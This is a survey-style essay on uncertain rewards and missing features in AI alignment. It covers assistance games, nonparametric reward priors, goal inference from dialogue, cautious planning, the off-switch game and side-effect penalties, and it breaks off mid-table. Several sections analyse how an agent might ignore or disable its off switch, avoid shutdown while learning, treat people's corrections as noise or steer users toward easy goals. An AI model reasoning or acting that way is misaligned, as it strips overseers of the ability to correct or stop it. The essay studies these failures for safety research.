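People usually teach an agent a new feature, or ask a language model for one, after the agent has misunderstood somebody. The agent might avoid the misunderstanding if its hypothesis space were big enough from the start or could add new possibilities later. But a very large space can still leave something out. A form with 1,329 yes-or-no boxes, for example, allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ different answers but can't record anything it has no box for.

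### A very large space of goals

Research on assistance games has reached about that size. An assistance game has two players, a human and an assistant, who share one reward function:

R(s, h, a; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, h and a are the human's and the assistant's actions, and θ represents what the human wants, which only the human knows. The assistant has a prior over θ and updates it as the human acts. Because its reward depends on θ and not on the human's approval, the assistant has a reason to find out what the human wants and to accept corrections. Such games are also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the CIRL in Carey's title.

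The human can also act partly to teach. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies games in which one action is enough to reveal the goal. When several first moves serve the task equally well, the human picks one that distinguishes this goal from the others, and the assistant interprets it that way. In general, though, the best strategies are too hard to compute during play, and earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals.

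In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. Here θ is a complete plan of the house, a grid showing which of ten block types, including air, belongs in each position. Each extra position multiplies the number of possible plans by ten, so 400 positions allow 10⁴⁰⁰ plans.

Each correct block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1. A neural network predicts the block type at every position, and the assistant uses those predictions to plan. If the network gives wood a probability of 70% at some position, placing wood there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. At 40%, placing wood loses 0.2 points on average, so the assistant does better to wait and watch. A standard algorithm that had to learn prediction and action together ended up building almost nothing, because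 its early guesses usually lost points.

Sixteen people each built a house four times: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for the expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and after the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

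Yet every goal in this enormous space is a finished arrangement of blocks. Some players enjoy building and want to put the roof on themselves, but no grid can represent that wish. An assistant that finishes the roof for them still receives the full reward. If the player tears it down to rebuild it, the assistant can only infer that they wanted a different roof.

### Rewards that are possible but out of reach

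Even when the space contains a goal, the agent may give it too little probability to act on it. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their network on houses that people had built in an earlier study. It tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, until the researchers added a penalty for abandoning its previous predictions. Most of the 10⁴⁰⁰ plans look nothing like a house, so someone building one of them would probably get little help until the structure was well under way.

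An agent that learns its reward from raw observations has the same difficulty. Suppose it has ten yes-or-no sensors, which can produce 1,024 patterns, and each pattern is either good or bad. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rewards of this kind, or about 10³⁰⁸, and the agent can represent all of them. But if it starts by treating them as equally probable, it can't use what it learns about one pattern to predict another. Even after learning whether each of 1,023 patterns is good or bad, it still gives the last one even odds.

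To generalise, the agent has to favour some rewards over others, typically those that treat similar observations alike. The true reward may then have a very low prior probability. Suppose that in the workplace of 1970 the true reward, which takes account of harassment, has a prior probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, while its best rival starts near 1. If each relevant resignation is twice as probable under the true reward as under the rival, the agent needs to see 133 of them to reach even odds. It also has to consider the true reward in the first place, and an agent that draws a million candidates at random from its prior has practically no chance of drawing this one.

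### A prior for features not yet seen

A Bayesian nonparametric prior reserves some probability for new features without listing them. It leaves the number of features open, so a model can use more of them as data accumulate. *The Indian Buffet Process* (Griffiths and Ghahramani, 2011) describes the standard example of such a prior.

The customers are observations and the dishes are features. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, drawn from a Poisson distribution with an average of α. The n-th customer takes each dish that earlier customers chose with probability m/n, where m is the number who chose it, and then tries a Poisson(α/n) number of new dishes. The chance of at least one new dish is therefore

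1 − exp(−α/n)

With α = 2, the tenth observation has an 18% chance of bringing a new feature:

| Observation | Chance of at least one new feature | Expected features so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 86% | 2.0 |
| 10th | 18% | 5.9 |
| 100th | 2% | 10.4 |
| 1,000th | 0.2% | 15.0 |

The expected total is α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which grows more and more slowly but without limit. After the first ten observations, each tenfold increase in the data adds about four and a half features.

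Griffiths and Ghahramani derive the process from a finite model with K features. They choose the prior on each feature's frequency so that an observation has α/(1 + α/K) features on average. With α = 2, the average is 1.67 when K is 10 and 1.996 when K is 1,000, and it approaches 2 as K goes to infinity. The limiting model therefore has unlimited features available, though each observation has only a few of them.

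Most of those features are very rare. *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs* (2012) describes an equivalent construction in which each feature's frequency is a random fraction of the previous feature's frequency. With α = 2, the average fraction is two thirds, so the first feature appears in about 67% of observations, the tenth in 1.7% and the twentieth in 0.03%. A rare consideration may take thousands of observations to appear, even if it matters a great deal when it does.

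The prior thus encodes roughly how many more features to expect, but not what they are or whether they add or subtract points. If a new feature is as likely to add points as to subtract the same number, its average effect is zero, as with the unknown lava weight, and an agent that maximises average reward would behave as if its list were complete. A more cautious agent would know that surprises are possible but not where to expect them. In this respect the prior resembles a catch-all hypothesis, which holds only that something not on the list is true.

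The content has to come from data. For instance, the scheduling agent could treat resignations as the customers and their unknown causes as the dishes. With α = 2, the hundredth resignation has about a 2% chance of involving a new cause. If a new cause would make that resignation 50 times as probable as the existing causes do, the odds that the cause is new become about even. The agent could then attribute later resignations to the same cause without having a name for it. This would help with a latent consideration, provided that the records contain traces of it and the agent can tell from people's choices whether the cause is good or bad for them.

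### Building reward features from an expert's list

*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) applied the Indian buffet process to rewards in a more restricted way. An expert supplies a list of yes-or-no indicators, called atomic features, such as "highway" or "hard left turn". The method joins them into composite features with "and" and "not", and the reward is a weighted sum of the composites.

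In this version the customers are the atomic features and the dishes are the composites. The prior therefore allows for more composites when the expert's list is longer, not when the agent sees more demonstrations. To fit the model, a sampling algorithm repeatedly proposes small changes, such as negating an atomic feature, adding a few composites or adjusting a weight. It tends to keep changes that make the demonstrations more probable.

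One test used a grid with coloured objects. The simulated expert liked squares close to the first colour if they were also very close to the second, and disliked them otherwise. The method found four composites. Two matched the expert's conditions exactly, with weights of 8.61 and −11.53, and the other two involved a third colour that had no effect on the true reward. An earlier method produced 21 features, and its learned rewards generally led to worse behaviour.

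Choi and Kim also studied 500 trips by ten San Francisco taxis. Their method predicted 86.3% of turns, compared with 77.1% for the shortest route and 85.0% for a method that weighted the atomic features without combining them. The composites also made sense. For example, one penalised turns on a highway except for soft right turns, which drivers make to take an exit ramp. In this experiment Choi and Kim required every weight to be negative, so roads could differ in how heavily they were penalised, but none could be attractive in itself.

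Each atomic feature can be included, negated or left out, so M of them allow at most 3ᴹ different composites, or 59,049 for a list of ten, although the number is nominally unlimited. Choi and Kim assume that the expert's list includes every relevant indicator. The taxi list covered the type of road, its speed limit, the number of lanes, whether it was one-way and the angle of the turn. If drivers had avoided a street because robbers had attacked taxis there, the method would have had to attribute this to a listed feature, such as the speed limit. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making* (2017) therefore describes this kind of approach as feature selection rather than feature learning.

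Researchers can leave other quantities open instead. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) builds on other work by Choi and Kim to infer the rewards of several experts without fixing how many there are. An agent using this method might place the women who resigned and the employees who stayed in separate groups with different rewards. But it would still have to describe the difference using the features it had.

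### Goals in natural language

Ordinary language isn't limited to a fixed list of features, so people can use it to describe wants that no designer would have thought of. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) builds on this to extend assistance games. An ordinary assistance game has one fixed θ, drawn from a prespecified set. The paper's open-universe assistance game replaces θ with a set of goals whose number and content can change at every step.

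The main example is a shopping agent. A user begins with "buy cake ingredients", refines this to "vanilla cake for 12", adds "no dairy" after the agent asks a question, and later mentions particular brands. Once the agent meets a goal, that goal leaves the set. One of the simulated users in the experiments chooses food by tarot readings and wants a dinner that suits their "emotional and cosmic themes". That preference can be stated in a sentence but would be hard to express as a weighted sum of product features.

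The reward in this game is the number of current goals that the agent has satisfied. Suppose the goals are "vanilla", "for 12" and "no dairy". A vanilla cake for 12 made with butter satisfies two of them, and so does a lemon cake for 12 made without dairy. The agent would get the same reward for either cake, even if the user were allergic to milk. The agent's actions can also influence which goals come next, so an agent that maximised this reward exactly would have some reason to steer people towards goals that are easy to satisfy.

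No agent can compute the exact solution, because the possible goals include anything a person might say. Ma and colleagues approximate it with a method called GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), but they do not guarantee that the approximation is optimal. After each round of conversation, a language model proposes new sets of goals, including some that the user only implied. GOOD then removes sets that have become unlikely or irrelevant, ranks the rest, and passes the ranking to another model, which acts or continues the conversation.

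One version of the ranking step uses a tournament. The language model compares two sets of goals and judges which is more likely given the conversation. The winner gets two points for winning and the loser two for losing. If both seem equally likely, each gets one winning point, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets one losing point. GOOD adds 1 to each total and calculates

score = winning points / (winning points + losing points)

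By default, GOOD acts on a set whose score is at least 0.85 and reasonably certain. A set that wins its first three comparisons scores 7/8 = 0.875 and qualifies. With one loss, it needs eight wins. Giving losing points for unlikely pairs partly protects GOOD from picking a set that is merely the best of several poor ones, which Bayes' rule alone does not do.

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot, and coding, both writing new programs and repairing existing ones. A language model played each user from a written profile. In every domain, at least one version of GOOD performed at least as well as agents that relied on the full conversation or a summary of it, at a slightly higher cost per round. This is modest evidence, because there were seven versions of GOOD and only two of the simpler agents, which gave GOOD more chances to produce a high score by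 luck. GOOD also scored much higher on interpretability, but systems that did not display their goals were penalised on that measure. Language models did the scoring, though their ratings correlated well with people's in a small check.

Each simulated user's profile specifies what that user wants, so the experiments show how well GOOD elicits preferences that a user can already state.

### Proposing hypotheses and ranking them

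A separate test by Ma and colleagues isolates the ranking step. They took 30 multiple-choice questions, each with five possible answers, and treated the right answer as the user's goal. In the first version, GOOD chose among 20 candidates, made by rephrasing every answer four ways. In the second, a language model had to generate ten candidates itself, without seeing the answers. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each method chose correctly, averaged over three runs:

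| Method | Right answer among the candidates | Model generates the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise tournament | 100 | 33.3 |
| Asking for the likeliest candidate | 58.9–63.3 | 32.2–34.4 |
| Asking for probabilities | 55.6–61.1 | 26.7–33.3 |
| Answering the question directly | – | 36.7 |

The tournament's large advantage disappeared when nobody supplied the right answer. This suggests that finding the right hypothesis can be much harder than recognising it, and that better ranking helps little if the right hypothesis is not among the candidates.

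Thirty questions are enough to show that the drop is real. By a standard calculation, 30 correct out of 30 is compatible with a true rate as low as 88%, and 10 out of 30 with one as high as 53%. The cause of the drop is less certain. A model answering directly got only 36.7%, so the questions may have been difficult, or hard to answer without seeing the options. The results also don't show how often the ten generated candidates included the right answer. If they included it a third of the time, the tournament picked it every time it was there, and the drop came entirely from failing to propose it. If they included it two thirds of the time, the tournament missed it in half of those cases. The models were also small, such as GPT-5.4 mini, and a stronger model would probably propose the right answer more often.

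A test with recipes gave a different result. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) used GOOD as a comparison in a simulated kitchen, both without a list of goals and with a list of the 30 recipes the person might be making. GOOD identified the recipe at 56.7% of steps without the list and only 49.1% with it, although the list did cut the average number of unnecessary steps from 13.4 to 5.0. Language models probably have enough information about pasta and smoothies to propose the right dish without a list. The paper's own method, which also uses the person's actions, was right at 57.5% of steps without the list. Asking about two questions per meal raised its accuracy to at least 75%.

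Good checking can also make up for poor proposals if the possibilities are few enough. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that infers which word someone is spelling as they stack lettered blocks. It proposes words that would complete the letters so far, then checks them against the person's moves. If the blocks spell "ink", "pink" is a natural guess until the person puts a t on top of the p.

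With the crudest way of proposing words, and 50 guesses kept at a time, the program gave the right word an average probability of 7% without the check and 16% with it. A better way of proposing words raised these to 13% and 18%. But each set of blocks could spell only between 145 and 807 words in the program's dictionary, so even crude guesses often included the right one. No version could have inferred a word outside the dictionary, such as a newly invented pet name.

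Language models can propose hypotheses fairly well when they can test them straight away. *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (2025) covers 100 tasks in which the solver must work out a hidden rule from examples. A system that generated and tested rules reached 49% accuracy, compared with 36% for direct answers from GPT-4o and 52% for people.

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) measures the proposing step directly. Its benchmark contains planted mechanisms, and it separately scores the share of these mechanisms that a system finds and the share of the system's proposals that are true. Doing the same for human values would require a complete list of what people want.

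### What a growing space could do in 1970

An agent that took goals in natural language would have had one clear advantage in the workplace of 1970, because users could have added goals without anyone redesigning the reward. Connie Korbel could have asked the agent not to schedule her with the man who kept pressuring her. This request needs no general concept of harassment, and the agent could have acted on it that night. After the public meeting in 1975, another user could have added "no sexual harassment" as a goal.

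But GOOD learns from the person it is talking to, and an employer's scheduling agent would mostly have talked to the manager. Even if it had also talked to the women, it would have stored Korbel's request as her own preference, because GOOD tracks one user's goals at a time. Somebody would still have had to propose a goal that covered the whole staff.

An agent might learn to propose such goals from behaviour alone. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain what people do, without any examples of correct explanations. The model earns more reward for hypotheses that are plausible in themselves and make the observed actions probable. A further term encourages it to keep several hypotheses open. In household and building tasks, small models trained this way inferred people's goals better than slower methods that search for explanations each time.

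The plausibility term could have favored the wrong explanation in 1970. Zhang and colleagues use it to discourage goals that defy common sense, such as putting food in a dishwasher, and in the household tasks a language model can supply the estimates. A model trained only on writing from before 1970 might have rated it more plausible that a woman had left because she was oversensitive or about to marry than that many supervisors were driving women out. The reward is the logarithm of plausibility times the probability of the observed actions. If the explanation involving supervisors made the resignations ten times as probable, but the model rated it a hundred times less plausible, its product would still be ten times smaller.

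## Planning and deferring under an uncertain reward

An agent usually has to act before it knows which of its hypotheses about the reward is right. The standard rule is to pick the plan with the highest expected reward. When rewards are weighted sums, this rule discards the uncertainty:

E[w·φ] = E[w]·φ

A plan's expected reward equals its reward under the average weights, so an agent that maximises expected reward behaves as if it were certain of that average. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues note in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that this argument assumes the agent can't learn more about its reward. Uncertainty can therefore affect behaviour if the agent plans for something other than the average, or if it can wait for people to tell it more.

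### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Take a robot with two features, progress towards its target and squares of a terrain it has never met. It draws two sets of weights from its posterior, (1, 0.5) and (1, −3). Both count progress as good, but they disagree about the terrain. Route one has features (5, 1) and route two has (3, 0):

| Sampled weights | Route one | Route two |
|---|---|---|
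| (1, 0.5) | 5.5 | 3 |
| (1, −3) | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 3.75 | 3 |
| Worst case | 2 | 3 |

An agent that maximises expected reward takes route one, while an agent that plans for the worst case takes route two because the lowest possible reward there is 3, compared with 2 on route one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned for the worst case in Lavaland, and the appendix to their paper on inverse reward design compares two ways of doing it. The agent can look for the worst reward for each route as a whole, and choose the route that maximises

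min over w of [w·φ(route)]

Or it can look for the worst reward separately at every time step, and choose the route that maximises

Σ over steps of {min over w of [w·φ(step)]}

The step-by-step version is more cautious, because a different reward can be the worst one at each step. Suppose ice is worth −3 and mud +3 under one sample, and the values are swapped under another. A route with one square of each totals 0 under both samples, so its worst case as a whole is 0. The step-by-step version counts each square as −3, for a total of −6.

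In a preliminary trial, the step-by-step version was substantially more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is because the agent works from a limited number of samples. Suppose there are five unfamiliar terrains and ten samples, and each sample has an independent 50% chance of penalising each terrain. The chance that at least one sample penalises all five terrains is 27%, but the chance that every terrain is penalised by at least one sample, which is all the step-by-step version needs, is 99.5%. The step-by-step version also gives every square a fixed score, so ordinary planning methods still work.

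### Choosing a reference point

Subtracting the same features from both routes doesn't change the difference in their expected rewards, but it can reverse the worst-case choice. If the robot subtracts route one's features from both, route one becomes (0, 0) and route two becomes (−2, −1). Route one then scores 0 under both sets of weights, while route two scores −2.5 under the first and +1 under the second. Route one has the better worst case, so the robot takes it.

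| Measured against | Worst case, route one | Worst case, route two | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 3 | Route two |
| Route one | 0 | −2.5 | Route one |
| Route two | −1 | 0 | Route two |
| The better route under each reward | −1 | −2.5 | Route one |

The reference route always scores 0 against itself, so the robot chooses another route only if that route is better than the reference under every sampled reward. Neither route here is better than the other under every sampled reward, so the robot chooses whichever one is the reference.

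The last row of the table shows minimax regret, which limits how much the agent could lose compared with the best plan for the true reward. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), agents that learned a reward by asking questions had much lower true regret when they used minimax regret to plan than when they maximised the worst case.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. A very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is if the reference is the initial state, and tries to repeat what it did in training if the reference is the average features from training. The third option, a softened version of the last row, compares each route with everything else available. The training features worked best, probably because the test maps usually offered a route like those in training. The researchers expect the right reference point to vary with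 the situation.

A person's behaviour can also serve as the reference. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) scores a plan by how much better or worse it does than a demonstrator, and can focus on the worst tail of the posterior. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that, under this scoring, the agent copies the demonstrator where it is unsure of the weights and departs from them where it is confident that something is good or bad.

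Copying is safe only to the extent that the demonstrator's behaviour is acceptable. If the scheduling agent of 1970 used the existing rosters as its reference, those rosters would score 0 under every reward, including one that penalised harassment. Any change that might reduce output slightly would score below 0 under some other reward, so the agent would leave the women where they were.

### What caution costs

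A worst-case planner can pass up a chance at an arbitrarily large reward. If the first set of weights had been (1, 1,000), route one would have been worth either 1,005 or 2, and the planner would still have taken route two for its 3 points.

Worst-case planning also ignores how probable each reward is, except that a less probable reward is less likely to be sampled. A reward with a probability of 1% appears in a batch of ten samples about 10% of the time, and in a batch of 500 about 99% of the time. An agent that draws more samples will therefore tend to be more cautious, even though it has no more information about the world.

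Liampas also tried subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average reward, and described a "blindness to success" in risk-averse planners. A variance penalty can make an agent more cautious than planning for the worst case would. Suppose the novel terrain is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 10. Route one then earns 5.5 or 15, which beats route two's 3 either way. But route one's average is 10.25 and its variance is about 22.6, so an agent that subtracts half the variance scores it at about −1 and takes route two.

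Neither kind of caution helps with an unrepresented consideration, because it affects neither the minimum nor the variance over the available rewards.

### Asking which side effects are allowed

A cautious agent gives up some reward, but it can recover some of that reward by asking questions. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) studies a robot that has to reach a switch in a building with carpets, boxes and doors. A feature is anything the robot might change, such as the cleanliness of a carpet. The robot knows that it may change some features and that others are locked. It treats the rest as locked until a person says otherwise.

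To find out which features are worth asking about, the robot first plans as if it were allowed to change every unknown feature, and this plan would dirty a carpet. It then locks the carpet, meaning that it must leave the carpet clean, and plans again. The new plan moves a box and opens a door. The robot keeps locking different combinations of the features it has found and replanning until no new features appear. It never needs to ask about a box that none of these plans would move.

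The robot may ask only one question, about a limited number of features. Suppose the routes take these numbers of steps: 4 across the carpet, 6 by moving one box and opening the door, 7 by moving another box and opening the door, 9 by going round the boxes and opening the door, and 15 by a detour that disturbs nothing. For a question about two features, the robot works out how many steps it could lose by not having asked the best alternative:

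| Question about | Case with the largest loss | Steps lost |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | Only the first box and the door are free: 9 steps instead of 6 | 3 |
| Carpet and first box | Only the first box and the door are free: 15 instead of 6 | 9 |
| First box and door | Only the carpet is free: 15 instead of 4 | 11 |

It asks about the carpet and the door, since the most it could lose is 3 steps.

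Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 trials on a small grid with ten randomly placed carpets. It always found a question as good as the one from an exhaustive search, and took much less time. A greedy shortcut did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few features, but less well when there were more features to choose among. The method requires a route already known to be safe. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up by the same researchers, covers robots that start without one. Its method tries to find a safe policy, or show that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

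The robot needs a list of everything it might disturb. In 1970, locking features would also have preserved the harassment. An agent that asked whether it could move women between supervisors would have been asking, probably the manager, for permission to disturb the harassment.

### The off-switch game

Questions about particular features help only with features on the list. Letting a person veto a whole plan is more general, because the person can object for any reason. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues model this as a game. A robot has one possible action, which is worth U to a person, and the person knows U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a rational person allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative.

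Suppose the robot gives U a 60% chance of being +10 and a 40% chance of being −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the action when it would do harm. In general, the gain from deferring over the better of the other two options is

min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}

which here is the smaller of 6 and 4. The gain depends on the link between the person's decision and U. If the switch went off at random, as in a power cut, waiting would gain nothing.

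A robot that is certain U is 4 gets 4 by acting and 4 by deferring. If it also thinks the person might refuse by mistake 10% of the time, deferring is worth only 3.6, so it acts. This is sometimes the right decision, as in Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) also find that an agent must be uncertain about the person's utility if it is not to disable its off switch.

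When the stakes are +10 and −10, and the person is equally likely to err in either direction, deferring beats acting only if the person's error rate is lower than the robot's probability that the action is bad. That allows error rates of up to 40% in the first example, but only 1% if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives a similar case, in which an assistant thinks a hotel booking is equally likely to have any value between −10 and 90 for Alice. Booking at once is worth 40 on average and deferring is worth 40.5, so the assistant stops deferring if Alice's error rate is above about 1.2%. At an error rate of 2%, it would still be willing to hear her answer, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

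Neth adds that agents which give extra weight to bad outcomes may avoid information, because they also give extra weight to the risk that it will mislead them. In the first example, if the person might wrongly approve the action, a strict worst-case planner would compare −10 for asking with 0 for switching itself off, so it would switch itself off without asking.

A designer can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because the robot would then have no basis for choosing which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues found that excess uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less useful, and that it lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from.

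### When deference runs out

An agent with a missing feature can become certain for the wrong reason. Suppose the scheduling agent has learned the weights on output, attendance and pay, and a roster scores 4 under every reward it still considers possible. The roster is really worth −10, because it puts Connie Korbel on shift with the man who keeps pressuring her. She refuses it. As in the case of the toddler, the agent gives no probability to a negative value, so it expects to gain nothing by deferring to her, and to lose something if she might be mistaken.

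More evidence of this kind can make things worse, because an agent that estimates β would assign her a low value after repeated refusals, which in the off-switch game is a reason to defer to her less. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a related risk in agents that modify themselves. Such an agent might discard distinctions that are unnecessary for its reward but needed for concepts such as consent or harm. It would then treat people's corrections as noise or isolated exceptions.

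Carey argues that the guarantees of deference fail in such cases because they assume the agent has the correct posterior. In Carey's sign-error example, adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty agent calculates that it should ignore the command. If 10% of agents have the fault and it matters in half of those cases, then 5% of cases lose 50 points, an average loss of 2.5. No strategy can then give the person a positive total. Hard-coding obedience to the switch raises the person's average total to 0.9, but the losses return if the agent can bypass the state where the switch works. Compensating the agent for being switched off is also unreliable, because even a tiny reward for avoiding the switch can be enough to make the agent avoid it.

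To obey the switch out of uncertainty alone, Carey writes, a system would have to be "uncertain about all things that could possibly matter".

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, makes a further objection that applies even while an agent is still uncertain. Suppose an agent considers three utility functions and has started to optimise the first. It sees people reaching for the off switch and infers that the second or third function must be right. A compromise between those two would be worth 4 on average, while people left to pursue what they want would achieve 6, so the agent prefers shutting down to optimising the compromise. But it might achieve 9 by avoiding shutdown, watching people until it knew which function was right, and then optimising that function itself. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their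 model, where the switch is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch first and learn afterwards.

Preventing the agent from learning wouldn't solve this. If it could learn nothing from people's behaviour about which function was right, it would have no reason to defer to them either. Arbital points out that once an agent has no more evidence to gather, it averages over its remaining uncertainty and behaves as though it had a single fixed utility function, as in the equation for expected reward.

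The available evidence can leave a person's true goal far from certain. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe cases where every best action under one goal is also a best action under another. If the true goal has one best action and the other goal has two, including that one, seeing a perfectly rational person take the shared action raises the probability of the true goal only from one half to two thirds.

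### Replies to the objection

Defenders of assistance games reply that an agent which has correctly learned what people want doesn't need to defer. If it correctly expects to do more good by staying on, shutting it down would be a mistake. On this view, the problem is a prior that excludes the true reward or makes it too improbable. The reply is sound, but leaving something people care about out of the features gives the agent such a prior. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is certain it should fill the universe with paperclips and uncertain only about which colour people like best.

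Another reply is that full updating may be a long way off, and researchers could keep improving their models of people in the meantime. That would delay the problem, though an agent with a small hypothesis space can finish updating quickly.

A designer could also have the agent assign some probability to a plan being bad for a reason it can't represent. Suppose the agent gives Korbel's roster a 95% chance of being worth 4 and a 5% chance of being worth −100 for some unlisted reason. Acting is then worth −1.2 on average, and deferring to someone who knows whether the roster is bad is worth 3.8. The agent needs no feature for harassment to make this calculation, but somebody has to choose the 5% and the −100. Neth argues more generally that a good prior is presumably as hard to specify as a good reward, which was the problem deference was supposed to avoid.

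Other replies try to make deference depend less on the agent's beliefs. Milli and colleagues found that a robot which plans with the single best-fitting set of weights takes the same actions even if it is wrong about β, the person's rationality, because changing β only rescales those weights and doesn't change which action is best. A robot that averages over its posterior may act differently if it is wrong about β.

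An agent can still pass their test for missing features if it fails to distinguish two actions. In Carey's example, a person always orders the better of two actions, but the agent records both as the same action. It predicts every order correctly, passes the test, and then always carries out the worse action. A scheduling agent that recorded only the hours of a shift could make the same mistake with Korbel. If she asked for Friday evenings with a different supervisor, it would record only a request for Friday evenings and might assign her to the man she was trying to avoid.

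Carey suggests a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the agent's prior, reward or list of actions is wrong. The agent would also need a reason to keep the module and no reason to disable it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't provide one. The system would let people stop the agent, though someone would still have to know when to do so.

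### When the person lacks information

The original game assumes that the person knows what the action is worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system they have. The assistant knows only whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

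| System | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which code it has. They refuse on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and approve on version 2.0, where the average is +2, so the overall average is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person then knows that a question means modern code, and the overall average rises to 1.75. So an assistant that fully shares the goals of a perfectly rational person still does best by sometimes acting without asking.

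The assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, or if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed. Partial improvements can make the assistant defer less. In a version with three operating systems, giving the person more precise information raised the best average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant asked less often. Garber and colleagues also show that letting the assistant send more messages, though still too few to convey everything, can have the same effect.

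In 1970, the manager would have controlled the off switch, while the women would have had the information needed to decide when to use it. Suppose a roster has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, depending on how a supervisor treats the woman assigned to him. A manager who sees nothing wrong approves every roster, so deferring to him is worth 2, the same as not asking. Deferring to the woman is worth 6 if she can refuse freely, and she can refuse without having a name for what is wrong. If fear for her job makes her accept half of the bad rosters, deferring to her is worth 4.

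## Caution that needs no list of what matters

Deference helps little when the person who can switch the agent off sees nothing wrong. Other methods try to protect the things nobody listed without working out what they are. Most of these discourage the agent from changing the world more than its task requires, on the assumption that a large change will probably damage something people value.

### Counting the options an action destroys

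The standard example is a vase. A robot has to cross a room, the shortest path knocks over a vase, and the reward doesn't mention vases. Breaking it is a side effect, a change that the task doesn't require. The designer can discourage side effects by subtracting a penalty:

total reward = task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far things have departed from some baseline, and λ sets how much that departure counts. The penalty discourages change without forbidding it, so a robot told to make an omelette can still break eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough.

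Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define d by what the robot can no longer bring about. A state is a full description of the world, including where the robot is and whether the vase is intact. R(x; s) is how easily the robot can get from state x to state s, from 0 for impossible up to 1. Relative reachability is then

d = (1/|S|) × Σ over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

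where |S| is the number of states. It averages the losses in reachability and ignores the gains.

Suppose the robot can stand in ten places and the vase can be intact or broken, which makes 20 states. Let R be 1 for any state the robot can eventually reach. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all 20 states. Breaking the vase makes the ten intact-vase states permanently unreachable, so d = 10/20 = 0.5. Walking around it leaves every state reachable, so d = 0. If the short cut saves two steps at 1 point each, the robot walks around the vase whenever λ is above 4.

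With two vases there are 40 states, and d is 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.75 for breaking both. A simpler measure, which only checks whether the robot can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so a robot that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking the other.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals instead of states. The designer supplies some auxiliary rewards, which can be random, and the robot learns Qᵢ(s, a), the most it could earn under the i-th of them after taking action a in state s. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the method, called attainable utility preservation, uses

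penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

reward(s, a) = task reward(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

In the room with one vase, each random reward gives every state a score between 0 and 1. Ignoring travel time, the robot's prospects under each reward depend on the best state it can still reach:

| Random reward | Best score after doing nothing | Best score after breaking the vase | Change |
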